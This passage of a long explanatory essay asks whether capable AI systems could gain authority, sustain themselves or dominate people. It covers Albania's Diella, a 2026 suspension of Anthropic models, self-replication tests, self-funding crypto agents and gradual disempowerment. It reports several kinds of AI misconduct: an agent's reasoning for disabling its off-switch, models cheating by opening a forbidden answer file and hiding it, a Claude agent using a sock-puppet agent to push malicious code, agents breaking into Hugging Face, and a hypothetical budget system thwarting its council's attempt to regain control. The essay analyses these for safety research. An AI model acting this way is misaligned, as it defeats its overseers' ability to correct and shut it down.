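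However, greater capability doesn't have to make a system's reasons incomprehensible. A system might govern better than people because it has read every relevant document and never gets tired, and still give reasons that any citizen could follow. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it, as with a crossword clue. Rost accepts that if opacity turned out to be the problem, it would be a technical problem.

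Rost also considers the objection that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get varied results on the same tests: central banks do well on accountability, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superhuman one could ever pass. Rost calls a gap in capability "radical" when it leaves overseers unable to judge the system well enough for the usual safeguards to work, so some safeguards fail almost by definition. The analysis is better read as an account of what goes wrong if people lose the ability to judge AI systems than as evidence that they will lose it.

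### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and rid public contracts of corruption. Diella had previously been an assistant on the government's website. In a recording played to parliament on 18 September, Diella said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional."

Diella held no office that the constitution could protect. The Albanian Government's list of ministers sworn in that month doesn't include Diella, and names Rama as responsible for the "virtual Ministry of Artificial Intelligence Diella". DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella made real decisions, and a computing expert told DW that Diella was "just a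 chatbot".

Rama said he wasn't delegating final decisions to Diella, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*. Digi24 also reports that anti-corruption prosecutors later put the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella under house arrest. They had not been convicted, but the case illustrates a practical problem with the idea of an incorruptible minister, since the people who build and run the program still have relatives they could favour.

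The avatar's face and voice belong to the actress Anila Bisha, who says she agreed to their use for the website assistant but not for a minister. She sued the government. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed Bisha's case to continue, so Diella could still be suspended because of the contract for Bisha's face.

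Diella received a title but no authority. Albania could have given it authority by amending the constitution and transferring real decisions to it, much as Scottish law made a small child king. Albania wouldn't have needed to improve the software, and no improvement could have replaced the amendment.

### Two models that a letter switched off

Nine months later, the US government sent a letter that stopped two of the world's most capable AI systems, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them on 9 June 2026, and both used the same underlying model. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

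On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which required the company to get a licence before exporting the models or giving any foreign person access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

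The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that the technique had revealed no dangerous abilities unique to Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

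The government's authority didn't depend on knowing more than the company. Anthropic thought officials had overestimated the danger and said so, but it complied with the order within hours. Estlund's distinction between expert and boss also applies here, though in this case the boss may not have been the expert. The models' skill at hacking gave them no right to stay online and was, if anything, the reason for the order.

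The order's legal basis was less clear. Because the government didn't publish the order, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* infers that it probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Officials had often sent similar letters about sales of computer chips to China, but never one this broad. A court ruling that the order was unlawful would have meant that the government had less authority than it claimed, but wouldn't have given the models any more authority.

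The episode doesn't refute Hobbes, because the models' developer controlled the computers and chose to obey, so nobody had to overpower the models. The letter worked only because people at Anthropic accepted that the government had the right to send it or expected penalties if they ignored it, which fits Hume's account of authority.

### Who makes an AI a legal person?

A state could give an AI system legal rights without giving it power over anyone. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) explains that states confer legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand all have it. He thinks most legal systems could extend it to AI, but that none has to and, for now, none should.

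Capability explains little about who has had legal personality. Some rivers have had it despite having no skills. A slave in ancient Rome did not have it, even though he could manage business for his master through a fund called a *peculium*.

Roman law wrongly treated slaves as property, so the law alone can't settle who should be recognised as a person. Chesterman therefore distinguishes instrumental reasons for recognising a legal person, such as making a company easier to sue, from inherent reasons, which concern its moral worth. If AI systems came to matter morally for their own sake, a state might owe them recognition before it granted it. The reason would be their moral worth rather than their performance, just as a baby's rights don't depend on what it can do.

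Chesterman's practical worry is that companies could use artificial persons to avoid liability. If a driverless car were legally responsible for its own accidents, an injured pedestrian could be left to sue the car, which owns nothing, instead of its manufacturer. Even well-designed legal personhood wouldn't make an AI a ruler. Companies are legal persons, but they have no general right to tell the public what to do.

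### Power without authorisation

The legal theorist Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, thinks this picture overstates the role of states. He argues that the power of autonomous AI doesn't come from law or the state, or depend on their authorisation. Companies build the systems legally, or at least plausibly so, but the trained systems then act in ways that the categories of legal and illegal don't fit, a condition he calls *a-legality*. Copying songs to train a model is either legal or illegal, but Veitch thinks an autonomous agent's later decisions are neither, because the agent isn't a legal person and penalties don't motivate it.

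But courts can deal with the harm something causes without treating it as a person. When a dog bites someone, its owner pays, even though the dog isn't a legal person. Chesterman notes that the law generally treats a program's mistakes as those of the person or company using it. In June 2026, an official stopped two leading models without deciding what kind of thing they were, which also counts against Veitch's broader claim.

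Veitch has a stronger case when a government has no company to write to. He cites research on AI agents that control their own money and computing power and run on blockchains, which are shared records kept by many computers. The researchers call this "machine sovereignty". A government might struggle to find an owner to fine or a data centre to close. That would be a serious enforcement problem, but being out of a government's reach doesn't make a system sovereign, any more than it made pirates sovereign.

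Veitch also suggests that autonomous AI is a rival source of norms because it guides people's behaviour. A river guides behaviour by making people walk to the nearest bridge, but it places them under no obligation. An AI's directions would become norms in Hart's sense only if people treated them as standards and regarded ignoring them as a fault, not merely a risk.

An AI system's capability could gradually lead to legal authority. A hospital that finds the AI's doses better than its doctors' might first recommend them, then discipline doctors who depart from them without a reason. A legislature might later make the AI's doses compulsory. Doctors would then be legally obliged to follow the AI, largely because of its capability. Hume thought that almost all existing governments had begun in conquest or usurpation, and that their subjects had come to accept them through habit. People could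 similarly come to accept the authority of an AI system that already had power.

This is the most plausible way for capability to lead to authority, but it depends on people accepting the system's directions, and a very capable system might be able to produce that acceptance itself. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. The AI's authority therefore gets some support from doctors who defer because they have seen the results of a fair trial, but none from doctors who defer because the AI has persuaded them never to run one.

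## Could AI systems keep themselves running without people?

An AI system would stop working if nobody maintained the power lines, even if every hospital accepted its authority. To keep itself running, it would need both skill and equipment.

### What a running model needs

While the coding agent moved the billing system, it needed chips, electricity, cooling and a network connection. Someone had to pay for these and repair whatever broke, and the authorities and the computers' owners had to let it run. A more capable agent could take over some of the work people do to meet each of these needs.

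| Need | Human work that capability could replace | What else the system would need |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designing chips and running the factories | Mines, chip factories and robots to work in them |
| Power | Planning and controlling the grid | Power stations, fuel or sunlight, and machines to maintain the lines |
| Cooling | Adjusting the equipment and spotting faults | Pumps, coolant and something that can replace them |
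| Network access | Finding another route when one fails | Cables, and accounts with the companies that run them |
| Money | Earning it and budgeting | Customers, and an account or wallet that the system controls |
| Repair | Working out what is wrong | Spare parts, and robots with good enough hands |
| Legal tolerance | Arguing the system's case | Legal recognition, an owner who answers for it, or authorities that can't reach it |

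Money is the easiest of these for a capable agent to get, because the agent can earn and spend it online. But an agent that buys chips and electricity still depends on the people who produce them.

A system also stops when any supply it needs runs out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a data centre's working chips fail each year and a model needs half of the original chips to run. Enough chips would last for more than 13 years without replacements, but if the power station had only a week's fuel, the model would stop after a week.

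### Tests of copying and finding resources

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured some of the skills that don't require robots. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results from RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The model would have to obtain its *weights* (the numbers that make up the model), obtain computing power, install a copy and keep that copy running.

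On 11 of the 20 RepliBench tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at the early steps of copying themselves, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to install the copies and keep them running. The UK AI Security Institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. It had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

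If a model had a 60% chance at each of four steps and one failure ended the attempt, it would succeed about 13% of the time. At 95% per step, it would succeed 81% of the time, so moderate improvements in skill could make success likely instead of rare. Ten independent attempts at 13% would give a 75% chance of at least one success, although each failure might alert somebody.

The institute's figures are more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better, but that doesn't mean they would try. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 never left OpenAI's computers. They reached the internet, but they didn't copy their weights or look for other machines to run on, which they would have had reason to do if they had been trying to survive a shutdown.

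Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers have also built a prototype computer virus that runs AI models on the machines it infects. Such a program can run without the owners' consent, but it still depends on them to buy the machines, pay for the electricity and replace broken parts.

### Agents that pay their own bills

Some developers call their AI agents "self-sovereign". *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) uses the term for agents that own the private keys to a cryptocurrency wallet and control digital assets. A private key is a secret number that lets whoever has it spend the wallet's money. Developers can keep an agent's key in a sealed part of a chip that even the computer's owner can't inspect.

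The best-documented experiment is Spore.fun, launched in December 2024 by Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which provides such sealed computing. Each agent created its own *meme coin*, a cryptocurrency that depends heavily on jokes and publicity, promoted it on the social network X and used the proceeds to rent computing power. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent produced offspring with slightly altered settings. If the coin didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent destroyed itself.

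For *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong followed the experiment for four months and interviewed its developers. The agents paid for their own computing and produced 13 descendants over four further generations. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

The surviving agents had a lot of human help. Automated traders bought up new coins as soon as they appeared and wiped out a generation of agents, so the developers rewrote the launch procedure twice. X could also suspend the agents' accounts, and the developers had a kill switch that could end any agent. Hu and Rong therefore call the agents' sovereignty "provisional".

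All the agents used the same language model, so differences in model capability can't explain why one outlived the rest. Public excitement about an agent's coin affected the agent's chances of survival more than anything in its original design did. One agent, Adam, announced that it wanted no "human-interaction features" in its descendants, while Eve, which had identical code, welcomed human suggestions. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to what each agent had stored from its exchanges on X, not to any intention. Despite its announcement, Adam still depended on people, because those trading its coin were paying for the computer it ran on.

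An earlier agent, Truth Terminal, got $50,000 in Bitcoin by asking the investor Marc Andreessen for it. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, note that the agent did not earn this money and that X could have suspended its account. They also write that even Spore.fun's developers can't terminate its agents. This contradicts their earlier account of a kill switch, unless the developers had since removed it.

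Even if the later account is correct, "sovereign" has a narrow meaning in it. Hu and Rong use the word for an agent that nobody can shut down single-handedly, and they explicitly exclude any claim to rightful authority. They trace this property to the infrastructure, so a sophisticated agent on an ordinary cloud service lacks it, while a program that follows rigid rules on thousands of strangers' computers could have it. Greater capability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The agent still needs those strangers, and it would stop running if they all lost interest and withdrew their computers.

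### What it would take to break even

In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), Qu, Zhao and colleagues describe four levels of independence. At Level 1, a human sponsor pays for everything. A Level 2 agent covers its own costs, and a Level 3 agent also sets up new copies faster than others can remove them. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies and code when conditions change. Qu and colleagues think fully self-sovereign agents don't exist yet but could soon. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, places self-funding agents in one of the emptiest parts of its classification.

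An agent reaches Level 2 when

E[R] ≥ C,

where E[R] is the revenue it can expect over some period and C is what it spends in that period on running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.

Qu and colleagues saw poor performance as a barrier. They reported that agents had a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects. That result dates from 2025, so it is a poor guide to current agents. In a hypothetical example, an agent that takes on four $50 projects a day and spends $70 a day would break even if clients accepted 35% of its work. At a success rate of 2.5% it would earn $5 a day, and at 40% it would earn $80.

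A stronger model may cost more per attempt, and competition between agents could push pay down until they are doing what Hyperdimensional calls "subsistence" labour. Still, a more capable agent can do better work and so cover more of its own running costs.

An agent that earns enough to cover its costs still depends on suppliers, and at Level 2 whoever runs its computer can stop it however much money it has. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents bid for chips and negotiate electricity prices directly with producers. Agents would then no longer need a person to manage their accounts, but they would still depend on the people who own the chips and the power stations.

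A Level 4 agent also wouldn't necessarily be self-legislating. Qu and colleagues assume that the developer sets the agent's highest goals and that the agent doesn't rewrite them. The agent could keep making money for years after its developer died and still be pursuing the developer's goal.

Hyperdimensional's essay argues that self-sovereign agents are inevitable, partly because some well-funded people intend to release them. That is plausible if "self-sovereign" means that an agent earns enough to cover its own costs and has no single off-switch. But the essay predicts that these agents will live on freelance work and crime, so they would still depend on people for their income.

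### If every human died

Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR proposed a much stricter test in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defines a *self-sufficient AI population* as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power supply and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Better software would let more copies fit on the same chips for a while, but eventually the systems would have to mine quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build power stations to run them.

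Cotra distinguishes self-sufficiency from human-level ability. A system could match humans at every task and still not be self-sufficient. For example, AI systems might be able to run every power station while people still did the work. If those people then died, the systems might not be able to build enough robots to replace them before the electricity failed.

She doesn't expect the gap to last long, because AI companies and chip makers would gain so much by automating their own production. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay this by more than a couple of years once AI systems could do the work. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

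The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees with Cotra in their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* He puts the chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years at less than 10%, gives 50 years as his median and thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. As an example of what could slow progress, he points to Starship's delivery robots, which already worked well six years earlier but still aren't everywhere. A useful robot has to be cheap, durable and easy to repair, and today's humanoid robots have much clumsier hands than people do.

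Part of the disagreement is about how many robots the AI systems would need. Cotra thinks a reasonably large AI population would need millions, while Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, they will have made about 5 million after nine years, which fits Cotra's forecast, but won't pass 100 million until the fourteenth year. These totals include robots that have broken down, so the number still working would be lower, and much lower if parts such as elbows wore out within a week.

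Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could recover the rest by trial and error.

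Cotra's reply is a good argument for the causal reading. More capable systems would need less instruction from people, and companies would have more reason to put them in charge of factories. But skill can't shorten every delay, because somebody or something still has to build and install the robots. Cotra also considers tiny self-replicating machines, which might avoid the need for humanoid robots. Lee thinks those machines could take decades to develop.

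Cotra and Lee disagree much less about the present. Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain of production and track how that number changes. That number would be a better measure of material independence than any test of what models can do on a computer.

### How much independence is enough?

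People and countries would also fail Cotra's test if they had to survive without anyone else. In the 2026 lecture *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Joanna Bryson defines a nation's autonomy as the extent to which it controls what happens within its borders. No nation has complete control, because its neighbours affect its costs, resources and people. She concludes that autonomy is a continuum, and adds that even sovereignty is seen as consisting of sufficient "mutual interdependencies".

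This is a good objection to any argument that AI systems lack independence merely because they need something from others, since even a bacterium needs sugar. A more useful test is how long a system would last if its suppliers stopped, and whether it could replace one that refused. A city dweller doesn't grow her own food, but she can go to another shop if one turns her away. A country under embargo can ration its fuel and look for new trading partners. The billing agent can't ration what it has or find another supplier, so it would stop as soon as the company closed its account.

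Countries that depend on each other can each withhold something the other needs, such as oil or grain. A company's billing agent does valuable work, but it can't offer that work elsewhere in exchange for electricity. An agent that had its own wallet and could choose which computers to run on would be slightly more like a country. Bryson describes an AI companion as a model derived from human culture, with trained guardrails and a memory of its user, and calls it "by no means autonomous".

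How much independence an AI system would need to keep running depends on what it has to withstand. If one company refused to supply it, an agent could turn to a second supplier, but if a government ordered suppliers to cut it off, it would need others beyond that government's reach. If everyone refused to supply it, it would need its own mines, factories and power stations. An agent that pays its own bills might keep running in the first case and sometimes in the second, but only something close to Cotra's self-sufficient population could do so in the third.

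### When people can't afford to switch a system off

Suppose the company dismisses the engineers who understood its billing system. The company now can't send invoices without the agent, so no manager dares to switch it off, even though its software and power supply have not changed. If all the people disappeared, the agent would still stop when the electricity failed.

A system can also run without people and still be easy to shut down. A solar-powered weather station on a remote island might run for years without anyone's help, but a visitor could switch it off in a moment with little harm to anyone.

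This kind of reliance tends to grow as systems become more capable, since people have little reason to rely on a system that does poor work. The reliance could even help a system prevail over the people who maintain it. But the company can reduce its reliance by keeping engineers who know the billing system and having them practise running it without the agent. Those precautions would not stop an AI population that had its own mines and power stations.

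## Can a system dominate or do catastrophic harm without self-legislation or sovereignty?

An AI system that needed people for electricity and spare parts could still do them catastrophic harm, or even dominate them without any right to rule, just as an army that depends on farmers for food can conquer them. It could do so without choosing its own principles, by pursuing a goal that people gave it, obeying someone who meant harm, or gradually taking over work until people could no longer take it back.

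### Why most goals call for resources

An assigned goal can be dangerous because of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as Omohundro's drives. Money and computing power would help an agent cure a disease, win at chess or count grains of sand, and it can't do any of these things if someone switches it off.

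Suppose the billing agent has a 90% chance of finishing its job if it keeps running, and expects a 20% chance that an engineer will shut it down first. If it leaves the off-switch alone, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If it disables the switch, the company may notice and stop the work for good. If the probability of that is q, the agent's chance of success is 0.9 × (1 − q), which is higher than 72% whenever q is below 20%. An agent with orders to preserve wetlands would get the same answer, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the job is. A more skilled agent would also be better at avoiding notice, which would give it more reason to tamper.

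The result depends on several other assumptions. The agent has to realise that it could tamper with the switch, expect to get away with it, and have a goal that doesn't count against tampering. If the company had asked for "a finished migration, or a stop when we say so", a shutdown would count as success and the agent would gain nothing by preventing it. The value of extra resources also depends on the goal. A second server might speed up the migration, but a thousandth wouldn't. An agent told to make as many paperclips as possible would always have a use for more resources.

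One objection is that "most goals" refers to all the goals an agent could have, and developers don't pick from these at random. They try to build systems that accept correction, and they may succeed even if such systems are a tiny minority of the possible ones. This is a good objection, but it means that safety depends on how well training works.

Another objection is that a system can have a reason to do something without being moved to do it. Most accountants are able to embezzle money, but they never work out whether it would pay. Training might give an AI system similar scruples about means, or leave it too inconsistent to follow a long plan. Sonnet 4's scattered answers about being disconnected suggest that at least some models are nothing like the single-minded agent in the calculation.

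An ambitious agent might also do better by trading with people than by fighting them, particularly while they own the power stations. But this protects people less as the agent becomes stronger, because it gains less from bargaining with someone it could easily defeat.

Instrumental convergence is therefore best understood as a conditional claim. If training produces a system that plans far ahead, has a goal it can always advance further and has no preferences about how it does so, the system will have reason to seek power. The claim leaves open how often training produces such systems.

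### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano thinks training may well produce AI systems that could dominate people. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9 November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. His definition of a takeover, given in Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes dominance rather than sovereignty. In a takeover, AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

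Christiano argues that developers train models by scoring their behaviour and reinforcing whatever scores well, which can produce a system that looks for loopholes instead of doing what people intended. According to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano*, he also says that some agents respond to penalties for cheating by hiding it better, and that a system can come to treat restrictions, and the people who impose them, as obstacles to its assigned goal. His argument doesn't require a machine to reject its goal, as Totschnig expects a general intelligence might, because a system that seized power to protect its score would still be judging its success by a standard its developers set.

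Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment by the company Goodfire that shows how a model can learn the wrong goal. The researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers that they told the models not to open. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers however the models got them, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire says that its technique, which uses signals from inside a model to reward an honest method, sharply reduces cheating. Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

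Christiano also relies on the test incidents of 2026. In one of them, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a Claude agent tried to get a human maintainer to accept its malicious code by setting up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. Wiblin's summary of the lectures compares the attack on Hugging Face to an attempted takeover, but says it lacked two main elements: the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome, and they didn't aim to take over completely. The Claude agent did treat a human as an obstacle, though on a very small scale.

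The step from cheating on tests to taking over the world is the weakest part of the argument. A model pursuing a high score on its current test has no obvious use for control of the world. It would need to pursue high scores over a long period, or aim to permanently prevent people from correcting them, and many copies would probably have to cooperate. Cooperation no longer seems far-fetched, since Fakti.bg reports that about 700 agents took part in the actions against Hugging Face. Longer assignments may also train models to plan further ahead. But as Booth says, the models were pursuing test scores, not world domination, and none of these incidents is evidence of a lasting ambition to rule.

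Christiano says he has no quantitative model of the risk. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast as they could, and he hopes the actual chance is much lower because they won't. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and called these personal judgements. By November he had raised from 50% to about two thirds his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating, so the September figures may be lower than his current estimates.

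A 15% chance of losing control of the world would be alarming, but outsiders can't easily check such estimates because companies hold much of the relevant data. Christiano said three METR researchers had spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion about the pace of progress, but couldn't publish the results.

### An obedient system with the wrong commander

Even if developers solved this problem and built systems that did exactly what they were told, people could use those systems to dominate others. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff their police and armies. Those people can refuse orders, or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government. Unlike Hume's sultan, a ruler with an army of obedient machines wouldn't need to keep his guards' good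 opinion.

Suppose a president who has lost an election orders 20 army units to close parliament, and the plan fails if any unit refuses. If each commander independently has a 10% chance of refusing, all 20 will obey only about 12% of the time. Real officers influence one another, so the true figure could be quite different. But if the president replaces the units with drones that obey whoever holds the codes, there are no commanders who could refuse.

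A government might automate its forces for good reasons. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, if people could control them, wouldn't take bribes, build their own power bases or challenge orders out of personal conviction. An honest administrator would welcome the first two qualities, but might not notice the loss of officials who would challenge orders until someone worse took office. The problem also extends to democracies. Hendrix (2026), in *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*, mentions a study by Sania, Ziosi and Barez of features that can enable authoritarian practices in six AI systems, some of them from democracies.

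In the example, the president dominates the country, but the drones themselves don't dominate anyone. Their capability gives the president power but doesn't restore the right to it, which the president lost in the election.

A small group could also use a capable system to cause a catastrophe without dominating anyone. A 2026 Persuasion essay that is otherwise dismissive of AI doom accepts that someone could use AI to design highly contagious and deadly viruses, but argues that the same systems could help develop vaccines rapidly. They could, but an attacker needs to release a virus only once, and a vaccine would then have to reach billions of people in time.

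One safeguard is to train systems to refuse certain orders, whoever gives them. This doesn't require self-legislation, since a mechanism can block an action without having principles, as the time lock on a bank safe does. It also doesn't have to make the system harder to control, because a drone could refuse to fire on a crowd and still let people switch it off. But whoever controls the training can remove the safeguard. For example, OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, for the legitimate purpose of measuring what the models could do.

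### Handing over control in stages

People might also lose control even if no AI system seeks power and nobody wants to misuse one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. States that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if AI systems come to produce most of a country's wealth.

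They also argue that people can't rely on one institution to correct another. If people lost their jobs to AI, a government could tax AI companies to support them, but these people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents, in which no single agent causes a decisive event.

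A city budget with invented numbers can illustrate the process. Suppose a city spends £1 billion a year and has 60 finance officials. Its council gives the budget to an AI system in five steps, and at every step the law lets the council cancel the arrangement by a simple majority. The city could get through about six weeks on reserves and improvised payments.

| Step | What the system does | Time needed to take the work back |
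|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasts revenue and drafts the budget | A week |
| 2 | Also pays bills and divides money within departments | A month |
| 3 | Also moves money between departments during the year | Six months |
| 4 | Also negotiates loans and long contracts | Two years |
| 5 | Also controls the funds and information needed to replace it | No workable plan |

At step 1, the system's forecasts are off by £10 million, compared with £40 million for the officials' forecasts, and the officials still rewrite its drafts. At step 2, the officials check a sample of its payments and find almost no mistakes, so the council halves the staff.

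At step 3, the system finds money for flood repairs in an afternoon, which used to take a month of meetings. The ten remaining officials can read its reports but have never rebalanced a budget themselves, and few young accountants now train for work they expect to disappear. The council would need six months to take over the work but has only six weeks, so it can no longer cancel the arrangement overnight. It could still take the work back gradually, bring in a rival system or give this one different priorities.

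At step 4, lenders offer the city cheaper loans because the system manages the city's debt. Suppliers' AI systems need answers within seconds. The council votes once a year on a package that no councillor fully understands. When councillors ask for alternatives, the same system writes them.

Finally, the council decides to hire 50 officials and take back control of the budget over two years. By now the system also controls the recruitment fund. An earlier council approved a standing instruction for it to protect the city's credit rating, so it delays the hiring. The lenders' systems read the announcement and raise their rates. The city can't pay the extra interest, and the council reverses its decision within two weeks. It tries twice more over the next few years, with the same result.

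Dominance begins at step 5, and only over the city's budget. At steps 3 and 4 the council depends heavily on the system, but can still overrule it with patience. At step 5, a determined council tries to take back control and fails, even though its legal power is intact. The national government could still rescue the city with its own money and officials. To prevail over everyone, AI systems would need similar control over national treasuries, courts and armies. It is also debatable whether the budget system dominates the city, because the lenders' systems account for much of the council's loss of control. People could lose control to a group of systems even if no single system gained it.

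The system never has legal authority of its own. Its payment orders bind the city's staff because the council has said so, and a treasurer who ignored them would breach a duty to the council. On Raz's account, the system might have some authority over officials at the early steps, when they can compare its forecasts with the results and would do better to follow them. By step 5, nobody can check its work independently, so officials have much less reason to defer to it, although they also have the least choice about doing so. Even if the city's residents grew used to the arrangement and approved of it, the system would still be a lieutenant in Bodin's sense, not a sovereign.

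The law is the same at every step, so reading it wouldn't reveal the problem. A yearly drill in which officials work without the system would be a better check. They would manage at steps 1 and 2 and start to struggle at step 3, when the council could still reverse course. Kulveit and colleagues suggest wider measures, including how much money AI systems spend without supervision and how many major corporate decisions they make.

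The obvious objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would notice and stop. Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who holds back will lose to competitors who don't. This is more convincing for companies than for cities. A company with costs 10% above its rivals' may go bankrupt, but voters put up with slow and expensive institutions, such as juries, when they value them. A national law could also require every city to keep enough trained staff, so that no city would be at a disadvantage. It is harder to see who could impose such a rule on rival countries. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they also assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while some work could still be done only by people, institutions would still need them.

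### Can limits on power hold?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, divide "intelligence" into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). By power they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that a more capable system isn't necessarily more powerful. A simple program that controls a dam has more power than a highly capable system with no network access.

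They expect people to keep control because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. They explain in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology that a system can't remove such limits just by improving its own design. For example, better software wouldn't give the budget system the right to sign loans, because only the council can do that. They therefore recommend focusing on how people deploy AI, and they argued that people could control AI systems without first giving the systems the right goals.

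The Persuasion essay rejects the idea that AI systems will "grow their own goals" independently of human direction and decide to exterminate humanity as a nuisance. It also argues that "intelligence" covers too many skills for anyone to say that machines will surpass people at it, and that chatbots are easier to understand than older software because users can read their deliberations.

The essay may be right that machines won't adopt self-directed goals, but this does little to show they are safe. The models that opened Goodfire's answer file, the president's drones and the budget system all lacked self-directed goals in the essay's sense. The essay's reassurance about reading a chatbot's deliberations is also out of date. Booth reports that models can be selective about what they write when they suspect someone is watching, and that they increasingly do the work without writing it down.

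Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger because it applies whatever a system's goals are. The main reply is that a capable system can use its abilities to gain power by earning money, breaking into computers and persuading people to give it access. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that a system resisting control could recruit human allies and exploit disagreements between governments, companies and the public. If a government tried to shut it down, people might not know whether they were seeing an AI out of control or a government abusing its powers.

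Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The writer Scott Alexander objects that there is no reason evolution would have made humans as good as possible at such tasks. They answer that human ability isn't fixed by biology, because people improve it with tools, including AI.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion, people may still grant a system power because they benefit from it. The council gets better forecasts at step 1 and cheaper loans at step 4, and nobody has to deceive it. A system could also gain a lot of power with only ordinary human persuasiveness if it could talk to millions of people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that power doesn't follow automatically from capability, but people control the external limits, and capable systems give people reasons to relax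 them.

In light of the events of 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. They still think that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but they no longer consider control a solved problem. They also see some support for their view that danger increases gradually enough for people to respond, because the agents' misbehaviour was discovered while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm.

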